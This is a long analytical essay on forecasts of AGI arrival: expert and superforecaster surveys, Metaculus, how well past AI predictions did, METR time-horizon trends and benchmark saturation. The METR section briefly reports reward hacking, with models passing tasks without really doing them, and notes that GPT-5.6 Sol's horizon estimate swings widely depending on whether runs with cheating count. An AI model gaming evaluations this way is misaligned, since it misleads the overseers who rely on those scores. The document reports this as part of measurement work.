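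One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the Institute was using intersubjective resolution, which uses a group's later judgement in place of a fact that nobody can measure directly. This lets the Institute reward accurate forecasters on a question that would otherwise have no agreed answer. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but not to report the answers as probabilities. In December 2025 the Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid description.

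Bouchard also objected that even the slow description assumed a lot of progress, including AI that can do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. The descriptions included no option for stagnation, which may have raised everyone's expectations. The author answered that panellists were meant to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true.

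The AGI question of 2026 avoids the main mistake, because its panellists gave the probability that a majority will agree that AGI exists, which is a yes-or-no event. But this is still a forecast about a vote. If a panellist who answers 80% thinks the majority would fail to recognise real AGI one time in ten, and would never see AGI where there was none, they should believe that AGI itself has an 89% chance before 2100. If they instead expect the panel to be fooled by an impressive system, they should believe the chance is below 80%. It is also unclear who would vote, since the Institute plans to run LEAP until 2028 and few of today's panellists will be around in the 2090s. Most of them presumably ignored these problems and answered as if the question were whether AGI will exist.

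### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had tried a different rule four years earlier, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For AGI, participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had surveyed AI experts with Vincent Müller, would affirm by a given year that it exists. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about threats to humanity, much of the time in teams. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

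This rule avoids arguments about definitions by leaving the decision to one well-informed person, but it makes the forecast depend on his standards, which may change, and on his being available to ask. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100. Forecasters who gave a 75% chance for that year can't have been factoring in his odds of survival, so they must have treated his name as shorthand for a sensible judge.

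Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the Institute, gives the forecasts as they stood on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched. She lists them alongside forecasts from Samotsvety, a small team of experienced forecasters who used a hard version of the Turing test as their threshold. The table also includes LEAP's figures.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 |
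|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Tournament experts | October 2022 | 45.5% | 85% |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 63% | 81% |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | about 40% | 80% |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | a little over 40% | 80% |

Forecasters seem to agree much more closely about 2100 than about 2050. Their figures for 2050 range from about one in five to almost two in three, while those for 2100 all lie within about ten percentage points of each other.

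The tournament teams' written reasons help explain this. Those who expected AGI early pointed to the scaling hypothesis, which holds that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthrough, and to a run of milestones reached sooner than researchers had expected. Doubters called deep learning a dead end for AGI, or thought that researchers would first have to understand human thought much better. They also pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions. One team attributed most of its disagreement to whether people were projecting from the previous year or two or taking a longer view. The claim that present methods will fail mainly counts against an early date, because in 2022 researchers still had 78 years to find other methods before 2100. One team added that they need not overcome every bottleneck for AGI to arrive during the century. Sceptics need a stronger claim to cast doubt on AGI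 by 2100, perhaps that the problem is close to insoluble or that a war will stop the research. A team that considered war noted that an arms race could just as well speed up progress.

However, the five forecasts near 80% for 2100 are not independent, because the groups were reading one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Teams in the tournament cited Metaculus's dates and AI Impacts' surveys, and one team suggested that deferring to such sources might be wise.

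The Bostrom question also had few respondents. Between 27 and 32 superforecasters and between 12 and 15 experts answered it, and only five of those experts specialised in AI. When the tournament ended, the Institute asked almost all participants a similar question. They gave the chance that by 2070 there would be AI that can cheaply and fully replace human labour, or that changes the world as much as such AI would. The median was 13% among 78 superforecasters and 25% among 59 experts. So the superforecasters gave a lower chance for 2070 than the smaller group had given for 2050 on the Bostrom question. The later question set a higher threshold, and participants answered it with no incentive to be accurate and no team to argue with. Hadshar's figures don't show which of these differences mattered most, but the 74.8% should be read alongside the 13%, since both come from the same tournament.

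Superforecasters used to expect AGI much later than experts did, but no longer do. In 2022 the tournament's participants also forecast the date of an "advanced AI" that could pass a checklist close to the one Metaculus uses. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. In LEAP's 2026 wave, the superforecasters' date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The two projects used different questions and probably different people, but the change fits the larger rise in the superforecasters' ratings on the Technological Richter Scale.

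### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and update as often as they like. About 1,800 people have answered its question on "weakly general" AI and about 1,900 its question on the "first general" system. On 26 October 2026 Metaculus showed these forecasts:

| Milestone | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
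| "First general" AI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |

Metaculus opened both questions in 2020, when the predicted dates were far later. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (Lifeboat Foundation, 2023) puts the early 2020 median for "weakly general" AI about 25 years after the January 2026 date that the crowd favoured in July 2023, or around 2051. In early 2020, the forecast for the "first general" system was about 50 years away. Hadshar reports that the medians had reached 2028 and 2040 by the end of October 2022, so much of the change came before ChatGPT. One of the tournament's teams noted that the date for AGI had dropped 15 years "in recent months".

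Since then the crowd's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. An October 2025 copy of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) shows a median of October 2027, almost two years later than the crowd had expected in 2023. Forecasts on the harder question have moved more. In February 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By October of that year it was June 2033, and a copy on Longterm Wiki shows April 2033 as the median in February 2026. Eight months later it was back in 2030. This two-way movement is healthier than the one-way movement of the HLMI date in AI Impacts' surveys. It also means that the crowd's date reported in a headline may differ from the current median by two or three years before the year ends.

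These dates are early partly because the checklists are short. A system can meet the "weakly general" standard without being able to hold down a job, learn a new one or work for a week unsupervised. The "first general" standard adds some robotics, but under the rules on Longterm Wiki, one successful demonstration of the model-car task is enough, as is one Turing test that Metaculus's administrators consider well designed. A system could meet both standards and still fall well short of LEAP's definition of AGI.

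The same rules could also delay a yes resolution for reasons that have little to do with ability. Somebody has to organise the Turing test, and a judge can try to unmask the machine by asking for something that the company's rules forbid it to say. A very capable system might also fail to qualify because nobody has tested it on the required Atari game from 1984.

Metaculus forecasts are less informative about 2066 than about 2030. The crowd gives the "first general" system a 75% chance by October 2036, so its chance by 2066 must be higher. In February 2025 the crowd put only 1.7% of the probability after 2199. Most of these forecasters therefore seem to think a system that meets this checklist is nearly certain within 40 years. Their reasons are harder to learn than those of the forecasters in LEAP or the tournament. In October 2025 the key factors that users had voted on included an AI becoming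 a student at an arts university in Vienna, which had 22 votes.

### Why nobody has a score for 2100

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The score can't be calculated until the outcome is known, which may take up to 73 more years for a question about AGI by 2100.

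One outcome would be little evidence of who forecast well. If AGI arrives in 2060, a person who gave it an 80% chance will score better than one who gave it 60%, but 60% may still have been the more reasonable estimate. Researchers test someone's 80% forecasts by collecting many of them and checking whether about 80% came true, but they can't collect many outcomes for the first arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

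Superforecasters earned their title in tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project, on questions that closed in much less than 40 years. It is unknown whether their skill carries over to a span that long. Their recent record on AI is not encouraging even at short range, because they underestimated the past 18 months of progress more than AI experts did, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

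Intersubjective resolution scores forecasters on how well they predict a group's judgement, so they can be scored before the outcome is known. This gives them a reason to think carefully about distant questions. But if the whole group shares a mistake, the forecasters who predict that mistake get the best scores.

A forecast that gives a probability for every year can be tested early. If no system has met Metaculus's harder checklist by October 2036, the crowd's 75% for that date will get a Brier score of 0.56, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%. By contrast, the figures from LEAP's experts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If it hasn't arrived by then, they will score 0.04, and that result will barely test their 60% for 2065.

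## How earlier predictions about AI turned out

Many predictions about AI progress made since the 1950s can now be checked, although it is too early to check forecasts of AGI by 2066. The best-known early predictions were decades too optimistic. In the past few years, forecasters have also made large mistakes by underestimating progress.

### The founders' predictions

In a talk to operations researchers on 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

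In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music of aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. He was right that computers could master chess and prove such a theorem, but both took about four times as long as he predicted. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after 40 years. According to *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, the theorem took 39 years, ending with a computer proof that made the front page of the *New York Times* in December 1996. Music turned out to be easier than mathematics, and most theories in psychology still aren't programs.

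Writers often date Herbert Simon's most quoted sentence, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up the famous predictions in their original sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services. But people would have a comparative advantage in something even if machines were better at everything, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving him the typing. Simon's words are consistent with a prediction that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980 and that people would still do some of it.

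Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed a more extreme prediction to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied making it. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Given these errors and Minsky's denial, it would be unfair to hold the prediction against him.

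In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970, he had pushed his date back and expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

In 1973 James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government, which then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its AI funding around the same time. Historians disagree about how much damage this did overall, and one calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" for the field. Forecasters did become more careful. In a large collection of dated predictions, Muehlhauser found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992. He thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job. So for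 about two decades AI researchers were not regularly promising human-level machines in 20 years, contrary to the common complaint that they have done so ever since the 1950s.

People who make this complaint also overlook the early sceptics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of AI in 1965. Most early papers on AI did not predict a date. The famous predictions come from the minority of researchers who were confident enough to name one, so they may make the whole field look more optimistic than it was.

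### A database of predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to look beyond famous examples by using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% chance in a probability forecast, and the median answer from a group of experts.

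The predicted dates varied so widely that gaps of 50 years between them were common. Predictions most often gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over anyone else.

Predicting AI in about 20 years is convenient for researchers because the date is close enough to make their work seem important and too distant to embarrass them soon. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data don't support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

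Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the column for how each person reached their date. Its label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who gave reasons were therefore counted as non-experts, and five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

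Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests two possible reasons, but the table can't distinguish between them. People who work on AGI may know something that others don't, or people who already expect AGI soon may be the ones who choose to work on it.

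AI Impacts also cleaned up the database, removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries that weren't about general AI, and adding some missing ones. This left 65 predictions, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Predictions made before 2000 put AI about as many years away as those made after 2000. This is a bad sign, because forecasters who learned as time passed should have predicted shorter waits or explained why the date had moved. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, which left little time for a change to show. The dates in public statements were also about a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people, presumably because people with surprising views are keener to announce them.

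In AI Impacts' surveys, the date researchers forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has drawn much closer since 2016. Modern surveys therefore don't fit the pattern of a date that is always 20 years away. Researchers have changed their minds, though the shift alone doesn't show whether they had good reasons.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included both short-range questions and questions about AGI, and 38 of its questions had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

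| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result, in July 2025, was the biggest surprise. A superforecaster who gave it a 2.3% chance would get a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The four failures are related, because language models improved much faster after 2022 than participants expected, and anyone who didn't foresee that was likely to do badly on all four questions.

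Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much better than the typical individual's, but showed no advantage over extending the trend.

Experts were too cautious again at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports LEAP panellists' forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, about three more than the forecast for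 2026. Three problems are a small basis for a claim about AI progress, although the score came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

The tasks that AI Impacts asked researchers about in 2016 give a more mixed picture. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the forecast dates with what had happened by the time it compiled its list, a few years ago:

| Task | Forecast | Reached |
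|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | Not yet |

Researchers were four or five years too pessimistic about two of the tasks that language models do well, but too optimistic about laundry and the video game Angry Birds.

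### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Other companies' driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so self-driving cars may turn out like chess, which AI mastered much later than enthusiasts predicted.

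Some predictions for 2025 were no better. Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, and *2025 in AI predictions* rates his claim "mostly false". Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and the paper rates his forecast false.

The most detailed recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues in April 2025. It describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superhuman AI within about three years. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures in the scenario's first year ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a step predicted to take two years would take about three.

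One cause of the shortfall was an overestimate of how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project says this happened because the estimate came before a trial by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, which found that AI tools slowed programmers down. The project thinks that by late 2025 AI was providing about the speedup originally estimated for early 2025.

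AI 2027 is a scenario, not a probability forecast, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says newspapers wrongly described the scenario's authors as confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Still, Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was similar to lead author Kokotajlo's median date when they began writing, so grading the scenario's pace is a reasonable test of Kokotajlo's judgement.

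Kokotajlo also published an earlier forecast, a 2021 blog post about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as almost entirely right, though the writer co-authored the AI 2027 scenario with Kokotajlo and so isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo's few errors included predicting that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years later than it did, and predicting a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

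### One bias or two

Kokotajlo's errors fit the popular view that forecasters underestimate AI's scores on narrow tests and overestimate its effect on the world. This may be because a company can train a model on problems much like those in a test, but replacing a radiologist also requires reliability, legal approval and a hospital willing to change how it works. The tournament's forecasters, who underestimated AI's mathematics scores, similarly overestimated real-world progress on a climate question. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

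However, several recent results contradict the summary. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that a group of forecasters had predicted too much progress. The Planned Obsolescence blogger's December 2024 forecasts for the end of 2025 were also somewhat too high on benchmarks, but much too low on AI companies' revenue. One of *AI 2027*'s authors, commenting on the blog Second Thoughts, says that revenue has also run ahead of their scenario, although progress on its other measures is behind. Revenue is a fairly good sign of practical use, because customers have to decide the product is worth paying for.

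A 2021 analysis of 64 AI forecasting questions found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred (cited in Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

Some of the disagreement may come from who was forecasting. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, so a group with many such people can overshoot in the same year that a more sceptical group undershoots. Timing also matters, because forecasts made before ChatGPT missed a sudden improvement, while people forecasting in late 2024 had already seen it and may have overcorrected. The type of work seems a better guide to the direction of forecasting errors than whether the forecast was about tests or the real world. Forecasters have mostly been too pessimistic about what AI can do with text, mathematics and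 code, and too optimistic about laundry, driving and other physical tasks. If that continues, forecasts of AGI under LEAP's definition, which excludes physical work, are more likely to be too late than forecasts of HLMI, which includes it.

### From five years to a hundred

Almost all of these scored forecasts cover five years or less, with the founders' predictions as the main exception. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead but learned little from them, because forecasters rarely gave probabilities and many of their statements were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, one group predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count.

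The best evidence Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, whose longer forecasts mostly covered three to five years. Their accuracy fell towards chance over that time, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed. Those experts were predicting things like elections and economic growth, and it is unclear whether inventions are easier or harder to predict.

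In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers to show adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Most of them therefore expected it by 2022, and by almost any definition they were wrong. But this is only one outcome, and the 42% who expected a longer wait were right.

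There is no evidence yet that people who forecast the short term well are also better at forecasting the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on threats to humanity by 2100 and found no correlation. More questions close in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so it would be another serious forecasting failure for both groups if he did. If he didn't, we would still learn little about the chance of AGI by 2066.

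Past errors give a sense of how far off a long-range date might be. AI Impacts' 2024 survey put HLMI 18 years ahead, in 2042. If that is wrong by the same factor as Simon's chess prediction, HLMI will arrive in 2096. If events run at 65% of the expected pace, as they did in the first year of *AI 2027*'s forecast, it will arrive in about 2052. If it takes half the expected time, as simple Python programs did when they took five years instead of ten, it will arrive in 2033. Simon's error is an extreme case, but even an error that large would have HLMI arriving before 2126, though well after 2066.

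Mistakes about timing are much more likely to ruin a forecast for 2066 than one for 2126. A confident forecast for 2126 is more likely to fail because researchers never overcome some obstacle, and past errors about dates are poor evidence of whether such an obstacle exists. Simon's deadline for machines that can do any human work passed in 1980, and the 46 years since are consistent with both a long delay and a goal that nobody will reach.

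## Measured trends in what AI systems can do

Researchers can also measure how fast AI systems are improving and extend the trend. The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the trend since 2019 continues, by about 2030 a model will have an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled human a year of work. That would still fall short of human-level AI, and the latest measurements are very uncertain.

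### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of each task. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, METR records four hours. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.

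Next, METR connects a model to software that lets it run commands. The model attempts every task six times, compared with around eight in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing mark without really doing the task.

METR then fits a logistic curve that turns the length of a task into the model's probability of completing it. One way to write the curve is

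p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*. The 80% time horizon is the length at which *p* equals 0.8, which works out at h × (1/4)^(1/b).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which makes *b* equal to 1. The curve gives it a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task, 33% on a 32-hour task, and just under 1% on a 2,000-hour task, about a year's work.

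The hours measure how difficult a task is for people. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours when METR first tested it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

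### From 30 seconds to 16 hours

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Most of these rounded figures come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The Opus 4.5 figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last is from METR.

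Estimates of the doubling time depend on where the trend starts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, with more long tasks and new estimates for 14 models, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Other recent accounts give about four months. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year if it doubles every seven months, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

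Some of the early growth in AI time horizons may have been easy to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer. He found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1. Difficulty does rise steadily above 30 minutes, so his result casts less doubt on the growth since then.

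The recent estimates are uncertain for a different reason, because METR ran out of hard tasks. It can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest it had. The 95% confidence interval for that model runs from about 5 to 66 hours, and METR itself calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its January suite of tasks. Human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in that suite. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that even the measured times come from a very small and biased sample of people.

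The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is even less certain. METR's June 2026 post on the model gives a time horizon of about 11 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. If the horizon doubles every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

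### Extending the trend to a year of work

A person working full time does about 2,000 hours a year. The 50% horizon would have to double about seven times to grow from 16 hours to that length. Counting from the spring of 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028 if it doubled every four months, or in the spring of 2030 if it doubled every seven months. It would take until after 2066 only if each doubling took more than about 5.7 years, roughly ten times as long as seven months.

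The starting point may be much too high, however. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) compares METR's figures with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Extending METR's chart to current models gives estimates 33 to 41 times as long.

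Part of that gap arises because METR's testers see a task for the first time, while a researcher at OpenAI knows the code and may need a tenth as long for the same job. That doesn't explain the full factor of 33, and Naam adds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but his data come from real work, unlike most of METR's.

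The table repeats the calculation from three starting points. The last column gives the doubling time at which the horizon would take 40 years to reach 2,000 hours.

| Horizon today | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each | To reach 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success on METR's tasks | 7 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 | 5.7 years each |
| 4 hours, 80% success on METR's tasks | 9 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 | 4.5 years each |
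| 16 minutes, 80% success on work at OpenAI | 13 | Early 2031 | Spring 2034 | 3.1 years each |

Naam's figures therefore delay the milestone by only a few years unless growth is also far slower than METR has measured. Whether the horizon today is 16 minutes or 16 hours has little effect on a forecast for 2066, though it matters a great deal for planning for 2029.

The more serious possibility is that growth stops. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and METR points out that tiny differences in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. Its measurements therefore can't show whether growth will level off a little above the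 current models or continue for another century.

A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would not necessarily match people either, because the tasks are mostly about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other skills, including driving and using a computer's graphical interface. The trends were similarly exponential but started from very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. AGI as LEAP defines it would arrive only once AI could do every non-physical occupation, including the one where progress is slowest. HLMI and FAOL also require manual work.

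METR likens its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer, who lacks an experienced employee's knowledge of colleagues and past decisions, could do in two hours. Witkin lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, nobody else is involved, resources are seldom scarce, and a mistake along the way rarely does much harm. A 50% success rate on year-long projects might also be too low for a worker to keep the job.

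However, many jobs don't require a horizon of a year. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An accountant's year might contain no task longer than a week by this measure. A machine with a horizon much shorter than a year could do that job if it were reliable and could remember its clients.

### How quickly models exhaust hard benchmarks

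FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. Its hardest section, Tier 4, began with 50 problems in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of a corrected set of 43, a score of 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared Tier 4 saturated 14 months after it began, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

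Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% between January and October 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 75% to 85% over a similar period. They attribute these gains mostly to better training for reasoning, and little to larger training runs.

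A saturated benchmark can't distinguish a slightly better AI system from a vastly better one, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model uses the systems' scores to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each system together. The index can therefore compare two systems that never took the same test, as long as other systems' scores link the tests they did take.

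GPT-4 scored 125.8 on this scale in 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and has grown by around 15 points a year since. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months, which matches METR's recent trend. The match supports that trend less than it seems to, because the rule comes from models on METR's chart and both measures over-represent tasks with checkable answers. We also can't predict when AGI will arrive by extending the index to 200 or 300, because no point on it is marked "human-level".

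Three flaws affect nearly all benchmarks. One is contamination, which happens when test problems get into a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it should have worked out. OpenAI found in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* also reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

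Faulty tests make models look less capable than they are, which is the opposite of contamination's effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so scores from before and after it aren't strictly comparable. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise on Tier 4. The best model scored 5% on the original problems, whereas a perfect model would have scored 58% even if 42% of them had been impossible to get right.

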